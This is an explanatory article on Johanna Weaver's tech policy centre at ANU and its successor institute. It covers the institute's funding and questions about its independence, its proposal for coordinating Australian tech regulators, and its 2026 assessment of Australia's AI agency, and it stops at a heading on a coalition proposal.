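# Johanna Weaver, the ANU Tech Policy Design Centre and the Tech Policy Design Institute

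## From university centre to independent institute: founders, funders and independence

The Tech Policy Design Institute is a non-profit think tank in Canberra. It works on tech policy, meaning the laws, regulations, strategies and standards that govern digital technology, including AI, privacy, cyber security and online safety. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian diplomat, launched it in January 2025 with Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar. It succeeded the Tech Policy Design Centre, which Weaver had led at the Australian National University (ANU) since 2021. The centre lost its university funding in late 2024.

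The Institute publishes research, trains officials, holds events and comments publicly on pending laws. It has no regulatory power, so it can affect Australian law only through the ministers, officials and regulators who use its work. Its largest recent publication is an assessment of Australia's strengths and gaps in AI. *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports that more than 250 experts from government, industry, research and civil society contributed to the assessment. Government and industry also fund the Institute, and some of their people sit on its board, so its history and funding matter to anyone reading its research.

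### Weaver and the United Nations talks on cyberspace

Weaver started out as a commercial litigator and then became a diplomat. In a late-2021 interview with auDA, the body that administers Australia's .au internet domain, she traced her interest in tech policy to the claim in Lawrence Lessig's book *Code 2.0* that technology "is plastic" and people can remake it. She later led the Cyber Affairs Branch of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, according to Policy Forum's *Johanna Weaver*. By September 2019 she was speaking for Australia at the United Nations, where she welcomed a new round of cyber talks in her *National Statement to the Open Ended Working Group* (Weaver, 2019). She was still head of delegation in April 2021, when Dooley (2021), in *Event Re-Cap*, listed her on a panel about the results. She finished her term that June.

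Those talks dealt with what governments may do to one another through computer networks, including whether the laws of war cover a malware attack on a power grid. Two UN bodies worked on these questions in parallel. The Group of Governmental Experts was a small panel, while the Open-Ended Working Group was open to every member state. ASIL's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace* describes the expert groups' mixed record. In 2013 the experts recognised that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 they added voluntary, non-binding norms of conduct. The 2016–17 round ended without a report, after the experts disagreed on how international law would apply in practice, particularly international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight.

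The next group did reach consensus, and sent its report to the United Nations (2021) on 28 May 2021. The report covered threats such as attacks on critical infrastructure, as Digital Watch's *UN GGE 2021 report* summarises, and addressed humanitarian law, the issue that had split the earlier experts. Weaver told auDA that she was especially proud of Australia's part in winning recognition that this law covers digital operations during armed conflict. This is her own account, and outsiders can hardly measure one delegation's contribution to a negotiation in which every country has to agree.

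Weaver also found during the negotiations that every country she dealt with, large or small, was struggling to keep its rules up to date with technology. She concluded that governments needed to change how they design tech policy. In the same interview she defended the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance, in which governments, companies and civil society share control. She thought the internet was too important to fall into "the exclusive control of any one interest group". Three years later she made much the same argument about her own organisation's funding.

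### The Centre at ANU

Brian Schmidt, then vice-chancellor, announced the Centre to staff on 10 September 2021 in ANU's *VC's update* (2021). *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre* reported that it would work on problems including who owns personal data and may use it, the power of the tech giants, online abuse, and foreign interference in democracy. Weaver thought the Australian debate had focused too much on which states might be hacking the country. She warned against "techno-utopian visions of the future", and in the same announcement pointed to the tech industry's substantial contribution to the economy. Her list of partners included business from the first day, along with government, civil society and academia.

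Accounts differ on when the Centre began. When the university announced it, a campus building had been chosen but no opening date, according to iTnews' *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre*. By late 2021 Weaver was giving interviews as director and had a podcast due in mid-December. Riley wrote in mid-2022, in *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run*, that the Centre dated from September 2021. But in 2024 ANU Reporter said the Centre's pilot programme started in September 2022, and the trade press repeated the date. The Centre was clearly at work before then, so either a formal pilot began a year after the announcement or the university's 2024 text is wrong by a year. Either way, 2021 is the safer founding date.

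The design kit that Riley described was an online guide to tech policy for officials and companies. The Centre worked on it in its first year with the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, and the Prime Minister's department, according to ANU Reporter's *new kit to deliver better tech policy*. The first modules covered policy principles, policy processes, and jargon-free explanations of subjects from AI to semiconductors. Weaver told Riley that public servants often misunderstood how a technology worked, and that companies sometimes joined a policy discussion too late to make more than minor changes. She wanted to involve both sides earlier.

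On 7 February 2024 the university made the Centre permanent. ANU (2024) presented the decision as an investment in national capability, with a new curriculum, a wider research programme and an independent advisory board. The university housed the Centre in the College of Law. The reporter Brandon How, in *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU*, quoted "overwhelming demand" for tech policy expertise as the reason for the new advisory board.

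The permanent Centre lasted less than a year. In late 2024 ANU withdrew its funding while cutting costs across the university to deal with a $250 million deficit (Australian dollars, as throughout), according to Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025). Brookes wrote in *Tech titans and govt seed Canberra think tank* that the university money "ran dry". Information Age called the Institute a spin-out after three years of incubation and did not mention the cut. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine, was by then one of the Institute's funders.

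### The relaunch and the money

The founders had a company in place three months before the Institute's public launch on 20 January 2025. Tech Policy Ltd was created on 16 October 2024, according to *What does Tech Policy Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, a page on Stoago, a site that tracks government contracts. Its charity registration took effect five days later, according to the official business register entry in ABN Lookup's *Current details for ABN 94 681 576 394*. On 3 January 2025 the company registered the business names of both the Institute and its predecessor, the Centre.

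Weaver became chief executive and Hawkins chief strategy officer. Hawkins had advised Cabinet ministers, worked in the public service and led digital policy initiatives on Amazon's international public policy team, according to the OECD's profile page *Zoe Hawkins*. Kumar was an entrepreneur.

The Institute receives funding through the Tech Policy Design Fund. Launch coverage named nine contributors: the federal departments of Finance and of Industry, Science and Resources; the technology companies Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Atlassian, Microsoft and Salesforce; and the Australian Computer Society, the professional association for technology workers. Weaver said the full founding membership would follow on 10 February. She said the model also draws on philanthropy and charities, but none of the nine is a philanthropic foundation. Gifts to the Institute have been tax-deductible since 7 July 2025,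 which may help it attract foundations, because many Australian private foundations can give only to bodies with that status.

The launch coverage gave no amounts. Government contract data supply some, and only for the public side. Stoago lists four payments:

| Buyer | What it bought | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Industry department | An interactive digital tool to support policy development | $220,000 |
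| Industry department | "Gold Tier" sponsorship of the Tech Policy Design Fund | $100,000 |
| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Cyber and technology training for diplomats | $79,000 |
| Industry department | An independent research report | $28,000 |

These four contracts total about $427,000, but the same page's summary counts only two, worth $106,000, so the total should be treated with caution. Stoago classes all four as limited tenders, in which a department approaches suppliers of its choice without an open competition. CivicGraph's *TECH POLICY LTD*, from another site that compiles public records, gives dates for the industry department's three contracts. The contract for the research report ran from September to October 2025, the one for the digital tool from May to June 2026, and the sponsorship runs for a year from 30 June 2026. The $100,000 sponsorship is the only available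 guide to what a contributor pays into the fund, and the term "gold tier" suggests that others pay different amounts.

### How far the independence claim holds

Weaver told Startup Daily that support from many sectors protects the Institute "by preventing capture by any single group" and lets it engage critically with all of them. If one company supplied most of the budget, its departure could close the Institute, and the staff would know that whenever they wrote about the company. With a dozen contributors, the Institute can lose any one of them without much harm.

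The Centre's closure is decent evidence for this view. ANU had no commercial stake in the Centre's findings, yet a single decision at the university was enough to close it. University backing did not keep corporate money out either, since Microsoft sponsored both of the Centre's reports on coordinating regulators.

But the protection depends on how evenly the contributors pay, which the public record does not show, and on whether their interests conflict. On many questions they do not. Amazon and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, but both would bear the cost if Australia imposed strict duties on companies that supply AI. Six of the nine named contributors sell technology. Having many funders does little to guard against a preference that most of them share, even if it guards well against one company's private agenda.

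The industry department raises a different difficulty, because it is a sponsor, a client and a maker of the policy under study. *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, a 2026 report by Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page, calls the Institute's assessment of Australia's AI capabilities "independent" and compares it with the Government's National AI Plan, which belongs to the industry portfolio. News of the assessment appeared on 19 June 2026, while the department's contract for a digital tool was still running. Stoago gives only shortened contract titles, which do not show whether that money paid for any part of the assessment. The assessment found that Australia had very high agency, meaning power to shape its own AI future, in only eight of 103 capabilities. That finding is unflattering to the Government, though a long list of gaps could help a department that wants a larger AI budget.

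The Institute also has links to its funders through individuals. Seven members of the Centre's 2024 advisory board joined the Institute, some as directors and some as special advisers. Directors govern the company and have legal duties, while advisers have no vote.

| Person | Post, as described in 2024–25 | Centre, 2024 | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Masters | Head of global policy, Atlassian | Advisory board | Director |
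| Kate Pounder | Former chief executive, Tech Council of Australia | Advisory board | Director |
| Tobias Feakin | Former ambassador for cyber affairs | Advisory board | Director |
| Elanor Huntington | Executive at CSIRO, the national science agency | Advisory board | Director |
| Julie Inman Grant | eSafety Commissioner | Advisory board | Special adviser |
| Rod Sims | Former chair of the competition regulator | Advisory board | Special adviser |
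| Brett Solomon | Co-founder of Access Now, a digital rights group | Advisory board | Special adviser |
| Rory Medcalf | Head of ANU's National Security College | Advisory board | None listed |
| Anthony Connolly | Dean of ANU's College of Law | Advisory board | None listed |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook whistleblower | None | Special adviser |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's first digital minister | None | Special adviser |

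Weaver, Hawkins and the chair, Geraldine Chin Moody, complete the seven-member board that CivicGraph lists from the charity register. Masters has the clearest conflict of interest, because he runs policy for a company that pays into the fund and helps govern the body that spends the money. Inman Grant's conflict is less serious because she only advises, but she was a serving regulator when she took the role. The Institute studies how Australia regulates online safety, so any judgement it publishes on her office comes from an organisation that lists her as an adviser.

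Haugen publicly challenged Facebook, Sims ran the competition regulator, and Solomon led a digital rights campaign group. An institute that wanted to please large technology companies would have picked other advisers. But all three are advisers rather than directors. The directors with a known background come from government, a national science agency, a technology company and an industry lobby, and one of the two founders on the board used to work for Amazon.

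None of this shows that a funder has ever changed a finding. To check, a reader would need to know what each contributor pays, whether contributors see drafts, and whether Masters steps out when the board discusses work that affects Atlassian, none of which the launch coverage reported. Neither Startup Daily nor Information Age described any such rules or quoted a critic of the model, and Women Love Tech repeated as fact that the funding mix "ensures its independence". In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, Ayres, speaking as industry minister, praised the founders' courage and leadership, apparently in Salesforce's own building. The Institute is independent in that no university, company or department owns it, but it is not financially separate from the companies and departments whose policies it studies.

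## The proposal to coordinate ministers, departments and regulators

The Centre's main proposal to government was a set of bodies through which ministers, officials and regulators would align tech policy. Weaver and her colleague Sarah O'Connor developed it in two research reports, *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem* in May 2022 and *Cultivating Coordination* in February 2023. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses supplied both reports to a New South Wales parliamentary committee studying AI in *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024).

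Weaver's usual example of the problem was three reforms due in 2023, on privacy, cyber security and digital identity (systems that let people prove online who they are). She wrote in InnovationAus' *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy* that each had its own minister, department and approval process. Yet a digital identity scheme needs good cyber security to be safe, and privacy law governs what the scheme may do with people's data.

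In *Cultivating Coordination*, Weaver and O'Connor described three kinds of damage. Departments duplicated each other's work. For example, the Government proposed an online privacy code and new privacy penalties while a multi-year review of the Privacy Act was still running. Gaps in the law persisted, for instance around facial recognition. Laws that solved one problem also created others. Weaver and O'Connor cited the 2018 law on access to encrypted communications, which in their view hurt Australian businesses and undermined human rights.

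The encryption law is a doubtful example of harm caused by poor coordination. If ministers knew the objections and passed the law anyway, they were choosing between priorities, and better coordination would not have changed their choice. The paper does not count how often poor coordination caused harm, but it lists eleven existing coordination bodies, nearly all limited to one theme such as data, skills or national security.

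### What the interviews found

For the first report, the Centre interviewed 32 heads and senior staff from 27 organisations in March 2022. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the Centre did not attribute quotes. Ten of the organisations were federal departments, regulators and other public agencies, five were technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Atlassian, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo), and two were industry lobby groups. The rest were mostly think tanks, university centres and campaign groups. Weaver and O'Connor called the interviews "representative, but not exhaustive". They did not explain in their account of the method how they chose the interviewees.

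No interviewee supported a single regulator for all technology, which the paper called a "super tech regulator". Many businesses now depend on digital technology, so interviewees feared that such a body would end up regulating everything. They also expected it to move the coordination problem without solving it. It could handle a social media case involving both privacy and online safety on its own, but it would still have to coordinate with every other regulator whose field involved technology.

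Interviewees opposed having one regulator for everything and preferred to give existing regulators more money and skills. But they disagreed about whether new powers should go to those regulators or to new specialist ones, like Australia's existing eSafety Commissioner.

The Centre also compared 14 jurisdictions and found that none had a super regulator. It counted 18 tech regulators in Australia, more than in any other country it compared. Only Australia, China, Japan and the United Kingdom had a formal body to coordinate some of their tech regulators.

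China scored 20 for the "maturity" of these arrangements, Japan and South Korea 5 each, the United Kingdom 3 and Australia 1. Each body received one to three points for its type and scope, plus one for every full year since its creation, so the score measured age and breadth but not results. South Korea's 5 came from a presidential committee that Weaver and O'Connor listed as "presumed defunct" nine months later.

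### How far to trust the finding against a super regulator

ANU's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022) disclosed that Microsoft sponsored the first report. Microsoft and the university shared the cost of the second. More than one of the interviews was with Microsoft staff. Belinda Dennett, the company's director of corporate affairs, peer-reviewed the first report and spoke at its launch. The Centre said it kept full editorial control.

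The public position of Microsoft, the report's sponsor, was if anything more open to a single regulator than the report's findings were. In April 2022 its president, Brad Smith, had publicly asked what a "Digital Regulatory Commission" would look like and whether it would work better than changing laws one at a time. His remarks don't fit the suspicion that a large technology company would rather face scattered regulators than one strong one. Weaver and O'Connor printed them beside their own model.

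The choice of interviewees is a bigger weakness. Existing regulators could lose staff and powers to a super regulator, and technology companies could face stronger supervision. Together with the departments, these groups made up just over half of the organisations interviewed. The best evidence that the finding reflects more than self-interest is that two campaign groups with no regulatory powers to lose, Reset Australia and the Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Tech, were also interviewed and did not support a super regulator either.

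British groups have reached different conclusions about creating a new regulator. Doteveryone's *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology* describes how the group set out to design a single internet regulator but gave up the idea because every regulator was already dealing with digital technology in its own field. The Tony Blair Institute argued for a new regulator for large technology companies that could make them write and enforce community standards. The Centre was therefore probably right that a regulator for all technology would be unworkable, but its interviews are much weaker evidence against a dedicated regulator for the largest platforms.

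### The first model and its revision

The May 2022 model had seven bodies. A cabinet committee led by the Prime Minister would set priorities and be the only body that could make decisions. Below it, a council would bring together the heads of departments and regulators under a full-time independent chair. Two boards would meet monthly, one for policy officials and one for regulators. A forum of 25 members from industry, civil society and consumer groups would contribute outside views, a panel of experts would advise when asked, and a secretariat would support them all.

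The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summed up the chart of the model as "it's complicated", but thought the complexity was justified. At the launch, Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, warned that companies that present tech as a special case may invite special regulation, How reported in *Regulation*. Weaver replied that every sector is unique, and that regulators had had decades longer to learn how the others work. She hoped the model would be ready for whichever government won the coming election.

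The Centre then consulted people in government, industry, academia and civil society, and published a revised model in February 2023.

| First model, May 2022 | Revised model, February 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee | Tech Policy Ministerial Coordination Meeting | Meets before Cabinet, which keeps the final decision |
| Council with an independent chair | Tech Policy Council | The head of the Prime Minister's department takes the chair |
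| Board for policy officials | None | Dropped |
| Board for regulators | Tech Regulators Forum | Meets quarterly instead of monthly |
| Secretariat | Tech Policy Coordination Office | Gains an advisory role for other agencies |
| Forum of 25 appointed members | Policy forums on particular subjects | Open to anyone |
| Panel of experts | Expert directory | Open nominations and a published record of use |

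Weaver and O'Connor attributed the revised design to the consultation and their research on overseas bodies, but did not give a reason for each change. Most of the changes made the model easier for a government to accept, because they relied on existing committees and officials. But the revised design lost the full-time independent chair, who would have led the council without also running a department.

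The Prime Minister would lead the Ministerial Coordination Meeting each month. Its members would be the ministers on the national security and spending committees of Cabinet, the industry minister, and any minister with a proposal on the agenda. They would discuss new tech policy proposals, agree on priorities and decide who was responsible for each task. The Prime Minister's department would then send related proposals to the same Cabinet or committee meeting. The Meeting could not approve a law or a budget, so a minister who lost an argument there could try again in Cabinet.

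Senior officials would do the earlier work in the Tech Policy Council, which Weaver also called the Tech Policy Coordination Council. Department heads and the members of the regulators' forum would meet quarterly to reconcile draft proposals and check whether past ones had worked. They would also approve the Coordination Office's plan and budget. Ministers and departments would keep their existing mandates, so the Council could not overrule any of them. It would also have no say in enforcement decisions, to protect the regulators' independence.

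The Tech Regulators Forum would expand the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which the competition, media, privacy and online safety regulators had formed in March 2022. The Centre wanted to add the corporate and prudential regulators and to cover all technology, not just digital platforms. The heads of the six agencies would discuss overlapping responsibilities and reporting demands and agree on a common approach. None of them could order another to open or drop a case.

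The Coordination Office would sit in the Prime Minister's department or another central agency. A deputy secretary would lead a small permanent staff and one official on loan from each member of the Council. The Office would be the first point of contact for companies, academics and campaigners, and would watch for emerging issues. It would also run the open policy forums, the expert directory and a public register of all active tech policy proposals. Departments would still write their own policies and run their own consultations.

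### A digital identity bill in the model

This example uses an imaginary bill that would let people open a bank account with a government digital identity. The dispute is also invented, but the steps follow the Centre's design.

1. The department in charge enters the bill in the public register, with its aim, consultation dates and a contact person. The register warns officials that consultations on privacy and cyber security will run in the same weeks.
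2. Banks, privacy campaigners and academics discuss the plan at a policy forum. The department also hires a cryptographer through the expert directory to check the design.
3. The privacy and corporate regulators agree at their forum who will handle complaints if a bank misuses identity data.
4. At the Council, security officials ask for login records to be kept for two years so that police can trace fraud. Privacy officials want them deleted after 30 days, because any stored record can leak.
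5. If the officials cannot agree, the ministers take up the dispute with the Prime Minister in the chair. The identity bill and the privacy reform then go to the same Cabinet meeting.

Coordination would let ministers deal with a conflict between two bills while they can still change both. Under the arrangements Weaver described, separate committees could have approved incompatible rules, leaving companies and regulators to discover the conflict later.

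### Real conflicts and real costs

The model is well suited to conflicts that arise because one department does not know what another is doing, but it is less useful when two ministers understand each other and want different things. In the illustration, only the Prime Minister's authority can settle the conflict between the two-year rule and the 30-day rule. The Prime Minister could already use that authority without a new meeting, but the model adds a regular occasion to do so. This depends on the Prime Minister being willing to spend an hour or more a month on tech policy with about a dozen other ministers.

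In a case study in the first report, the ANU researcher Jensen Sass described how the United States divided biotechnology among five agencies in 1984 and set up a committee to coordinate them and handle disputes over jurisdiction. The agencies applied the guidelines inconsistently, companies looked for the easiest route to approval, and some agencies approved products that others had refused. In 1986 the US government added a rule that one agency would lead on any product that fell under more than one agency. The committee had not been enough without a clear decision about who was in charge. The closest equivalent in the Centre's model is the Ministerial Meeting's power to name an owner for each task, but that power covers putting policy into practice and does not change the regulators' legal powers.

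Weaver argued in InnovationAus that the model would be "largely cost neutral". This is true of new spending, which would cover only the deputy secretary who runs the Office. But departments and regulators would keep paying the staff they lent, and would normally split the Office's running costs equally. If the Council had 15 members (the Centre did not fix a number), they would give up 15 full-time officials between them.

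An equal split would also take up a larger part of the smallest bodies' budgets. One industry executive had told the Centre that the privacy regulator was poorly funded compared with the eSafety Commissioner. Under this rule, the privacy regulator would pay the same share as the Treasury. Members could change the split only by unanimous agreement, so any member that benefited from it could block a change.

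### What government did

Before the Centre's first report, opposition Labor members of a parliamentary committee on social media had recommended a council of technology regulators modelled on the one for financial regulators. Weaver and O'Connor quoted them and built on the idea in proposing their own council. DP-REG also preceded the report. It was public by 11 March 2022, when the Centre had done about two-thirds of its interviews. How reported that DP-REG's founders based it on a similar forum in the United Kingdom. Most interviewees welcomed DP-REG as a first step, but noted that it had no budget or permanent secretariat and did not include policy departments.

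DP-REG has since become more established. Its members have published working papers on AI and algorithms, and in May 2026 they backed minimum standards for how platforms handle complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards* (2026). In the final report of its 2020–25 inquiry into digital platforms, the competition regulator recommended that the Government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum, as DP-REG noted in a joint statement of support. The competition regulator is one of DP-REG's four members, so all of this support came from inside the forum.

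The four regulators then signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026), more than four years after their forum began. *Regulators strengthen joint oversight of digital platforms*, from the privacy regulator, OAIC, describes the memorandum as covering information sharing, where the law allows it, and coordinated work on scams, privacy, online safety and competition.

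This is the kind of cooperation the Centre wanted, but DP-REG did not become the Centre's Tech Regulators Forum. DP-REG's 2026 work programme lists the same four members as in 2022, without the corporate or prudential regulator, and still focuses on digital platforms. Similar groups have also grown elsewhere. In Ireland, the government promised to strengthen the four-member Digital Regulators Group as part of a national digital and AI strategy. Regulators with overlapping cases have their own reasons to cooperate, so it is hard to tell how much the Centre contributed to DP-REG's growth.

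Talk in Canberra in 2024 of a digital affairs ministry went against the Centre's advice. Weaver had rejected both centralisation and a "tech czar", arguing that they would divide government into "tech" and "the rest". The National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws, which is consistent with the Centre's preference for existing regulators, but it also set up an AI Safety Institute, which was not part of the coordination model.

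The Centre had access to the officials who could have adopted its model. In late 2022 Weaver discussed the first report with Richard Windeyer, a deputy secretary in the federal communications department, in a conversation released on her podcast, Tech Mirror. DP-REG peer-reviewed the second report. In February 2023 Weaver wrote to the Treasury, which was consulting on the competition regulator's proposed reforms for digital platforms. Her two-page letter, the Tech Policy Design Centre's *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023), repeated the case for strengthening existing regulators and announced the coming coordination model, but took no position on the reforms.

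Outside government, *The art of executing effective technology policy*, a commentary in InnovationAus, called the Centre's work a "welcome contribution" and proposed a similar framework. Bennett Moses, who gave both reports to the New South Wales committee in April 2024, was already involved in the project. She had peer-reviewed the second report, and the first report's plan for the secretariat had drawn on her earlier research.

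## How much power Australia has over AI: the Institute's assessment and Weaver's coalition proposal

The coordination model dealt with how the federal government organises its own ministers and regulators. Much of AI is beyond their reach because foreign companies build the most advanced systems and the chips that run them. In its June 2026 assessment, the Institute tried to measure how much power Australia has over AI despite this. In an earlier essay, Weaver and Hawkins proposed that Australia gain more power by acting with other countries.

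### From sovereignty to agency

"AI sovereignty" means a country's control over the AI it depends on, though many people equate it with self-sufficiency. Hodgman and colleagues object that the term now covers everything from strategic self-reliance to cultural preservation. They also think treating sovereignty as all or nothing leaves most countries disempowered. In Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Research reveals Australia's AI advantages are overlooked*, Weaver called the choice between complete self-sufficiency and complete dependence a "false binary" because every country relies on others somewhere in the supply chain.

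A data centre in Sydney might run on Australian electricity and hold medical records under Australian privacy law, but use imported chips and an American model. It is much easier to say how much power Australia has over the records, the chips and the model separately than to say whether the whole arrangement is "sovereign AI".

The Institute's alternative is AI agency, the power of a country to shape its AI future. It keeps control as one part and adds three others. For a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, the four parts might look like this:

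- Access: the hospital can get a good system from abroad, through commercial or diplomatic partnerships.
- Control: Australian authorities can decide how the system may be used and who sees the scans.
- Choice: the hospital can switch to another system if its supplier fails or withdraws.
- Leverage: other countries want something Australia has, such as medical data, and Australia can bargain with it.

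These parts can conflict. Strict control over where scans may go could drive away a foreign supplier and so reduce access.

### How the AI Agency Tool works

The AI Agency Tool applies this idea to one capability at a time.

1. The assessors start from a list of 103 capabilities in six layers. ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025), a summary by the Australian Computer Society, gives the layers in the draft version as infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance.
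2. They rate the country's maturity in each capability, meaning how developed it is. "Emerging" is one of the ratings.
3. They assess access, control, choice and leverage, which together make up the "sovereignty spectrum", and produce a sovereignty rating.
4. They judge how scarce the capability is worldwide.
5. They combine maturity, sovereignty and scarcity into an AI agency score, which Hodgman and colleagues describe as a measure of national competitive advantage.
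6. They recommend an action, such as building a capability, maintaining it or using it as leverage.

The table applies these steps to a strong capability and a weak one. The scores are the Institute's, but the reasoning in the rows above them is illustrative.

| Step | Critical minerals | Frontier models (the most capable AI systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Australia has a large mining industry | No Australian developer rivals the American leaders |
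| Access | Deposits are at home, but much of the processing happens abroad | Australians can buy American models while the US government and the developers allow it |
| Control | Governments can license mines and restrict exports | Canberra can regulate local use but cannot decide what an American company trains or withdraws |
| Choice | Miners can look for other buyers | Only a few developers offer comparable models |
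| Leverage | Manufacturers abroad need the minerals | Other countries do not depend on Australian models |
| Scarcity | Few countries can supply some minerals at scale | Very few countries can build such models |
| Agency score | Very high | Low |
| Action | Trade minerals for a secure supply of AI chips | Secure access instead of trying to build a rival |

Hawkins, the assessment's lead author, proposed trading minerals for chips and compared this with the Prime Minister's use of Australian gas reserves to secure diesel supplies. The proposal is the clearest example of what the Institute means by leverage, but it would be hard to carry out. Private companies own most of the minerals once they have mined them, so the Government would need to restrict exports or buy a stockpile before it had anything to trade. The countries that buy the minerals also may not be the ones that decide who gets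 the chips.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

The Institute's consultation draft, published in November 2025, had 101 capabilities and two final scores, one for AI power and one for AI opportunity. The final version has 103 capabilities and a single agency score. The Institute also renamed the four-part spectrum from "agency spectrum" to "sovereignty spectrum".

The new name reflects a change in the argument. According to ACS, the draft proposed replacing the concept of sovereignty with agency. In the final version, Hodgman and colleagues expand the concept instead and deny any "rejection, dilution or abandonment" of it. This probably makes the idea easier for governments to adopt, since a minister who has promised sovereignty can use the Tool without taking the promise back.

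It also leaves "agency" with two meanings. Rebecca Razavi presented the research at the Oxford Internet Institute between the two versions, in a talk titled *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (Razavi, 2026), and used "agency" to mean a country's capacity to steer outcomes. The final report keeps that meaning, but its score measures competitive advantage, which can be very different. Australia could steer how doctors use AI by writing and enforcing strict rules for hospitals, without having any advantage over other countries in medical AI.

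### Results for Australia

The Institute found that Australia has very high agency in eight capabilities, high agency in 58 and low agency in only two. The remaining 35 fall between high and low. Salivio reported that the top eight include critical minerals, medical data and geospatial data (information tied to places, such as satellite maps). International influence is also among the eight.

Most of Australia's AI capabilities were still at an emerging stage of maturity, but the Institute rated the country's agency high or very high in 66 capabilities, nearly two-thirds of the total, because the agency score also counts sovereignty and scarcity. The Institute's main message, that Australia is in a stronger position than people think, therefore depends on judgements about how securely Australia holds its capabilities and how much they matter to others, not on how developed they are.

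The Institute then compared these results with the National AI Plan. The Plan's significant commitments covered data centres, public cloud (commercial computing services open to any customer), general AI applications, adoption by government and small business, and international engagement. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, all of them matched the evidence on where Australia should build, leverage or maintain an advantage.

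This is a weaker endorsement than it seems, because a government that chose capabilities at random would pick one with high or very high agency nearly two-thirds of the time. "Build, leverage or maintain" also covers both weaknesses worth fixing and strengths worth keeping, so a commitment would fail the test only if the Institute had advised leaving that capability alone.

The comparison is more informative about what the Plan left out. Only two of the eight greatest strengths, geospatial data and international influence, had significant commitments behind them. Critical minerals and medical data were among the six that did not, at least as part of AI policy. The Institute wanted the Government to give those six more money or better coordination. It also named several gaps to close:

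- computing power for the public sector and for research in the public interest
- inclusive and discerning adoption of AI
- models that reflect Australia's cultures
- regulatory oversight

These gaps are some evidence that the Institute's funders did not dictate the results. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the funders, sell cloud computing and would welcome the finding that data centres and public cloud are Australian strengths, but they have less reason to welcome a call for public computing power or stronger oversight.

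The Institute accepted some of the Plan's omissions. It said that these "strategic silences" lined up with areas where Australia has low agency, such as making AI chips and building frontier models. This is sensible, but the press coverage refers to "many" such capabilities, while the assessment rated only two as low. Either those two examples are nearly the whole list, or the Institute was also counting capabilities with middling scores.

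### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores depend heavily on expert judgement. ACS noted that the draft had found limited or no evidence for several capabilities. The consultation asked people whether Australia's maturity ratings were too high or too low, and whether particular capabilities were scarcer than the draft suggested. Outside experts can correct mistakes this way, but many of them work in the fields being assessed. A specialist in medical data knows Australia's position well but also has a reason to want medical data on a list of national priorities. ACS funded the project, took part in the consultation and contributed expert review.

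Combining ratings can also hide the one that matters most. Suppose Australia scored 5 out of 5 for access to frontier models, 1 for control, 3 for choice and 1 for leverage (these numbers are invented). The average would be 2.5, which looks tolerable. If the United States then cut off access, the 5 would become a 1, and the high rating would not have shown that risk.

Counting capabilities causes a similar problem. Frontier models account for only one or a few of the 103 capabilities listed, but many of the others depend on them. Small businesses that adopt AI usually use a product built on someone else's model, as do many government agencies. If Australia lost access to the best American models, its position in applications and adoption would worsen too. "Low in only two" is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the country is, because dozens of other capabilities may depend on those two.

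A low score also doesn't show how much a weakness matters, because Australia could score low on a capability it can safely ignore. Frontier models are scarce, which is an advantage for the countries that have them and a danger for those that don't. A measure of competitive advantage captures the advantage much better than the danger.

The Institute has a partial answer to these objections. It scores each capability separately, so readers can see that chips and frontier models are weak points. It also says the purpose is to reduce critical dependencies and use strengths to offset vulnerabilities, and does not claim that 66 good scores cancel out two bad ones. The objections apply more to the totals emphasised in the publicity than to the Tool itself.

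### Dependence on American models

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, published in August 2026, starts from Australia's weak position. Australia needs frontier AI, and the hardware to train and run it, for its security and economy. China is not a realistic supplier for the uses that matter most, because of security concerns and Australia's alliances, which leaves the United States. The report therefore calls dependence a "structural reality" that Australia did not choose. It recommends managing the dependence deliberately, by securing continued access on terms that suit Australia.

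The Institute would agree with much of this. It doesn't want Australia to build frontier models either, and it counts access as one of the four parts of sovereignty. The disagreement is about bargaining power. The Institute thinks Australia has "valuable cards in its hand", in Hawkins' phrase, while the United States Studies Centre argues that Australia has not yet reckoned with how much it depends on one country. Australia's bargaining power depends on whether Washington needs Australian minerals, data or data centre sites badly enough to guarantee access in return, and the agency scores cannot settle that.

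On 15 June 2026, the same month the Institute published its results, Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) mentioned in passing that the US government had banned foreign use of the best models from Anthropic, an American AI company. A brief mention in a mapping industry magazine is thin evidence for how far the ban went or how long it lasted. Critics of dependence fear this kind of restriction, but it would have come too late to count in the Institute's assessment, which covers Australia's position in 2025. The Institute has since discussed the subject in an episode of Weaver's podcast, *AI Agency & Mythos 5*, named partly after an Anthropic model.

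Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. According to Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that Australia should build its own AI capability from the ground up rather than rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia. They urged the Government to buy from local firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The companies among them would profit from such a policy, but they have a point that the Tool handles badly. If a foreign government can cut off a country's access to foreign AI, the country's current competitive advantage is a poor guide to what it should build.

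### The proposal for an Australian-led coalition

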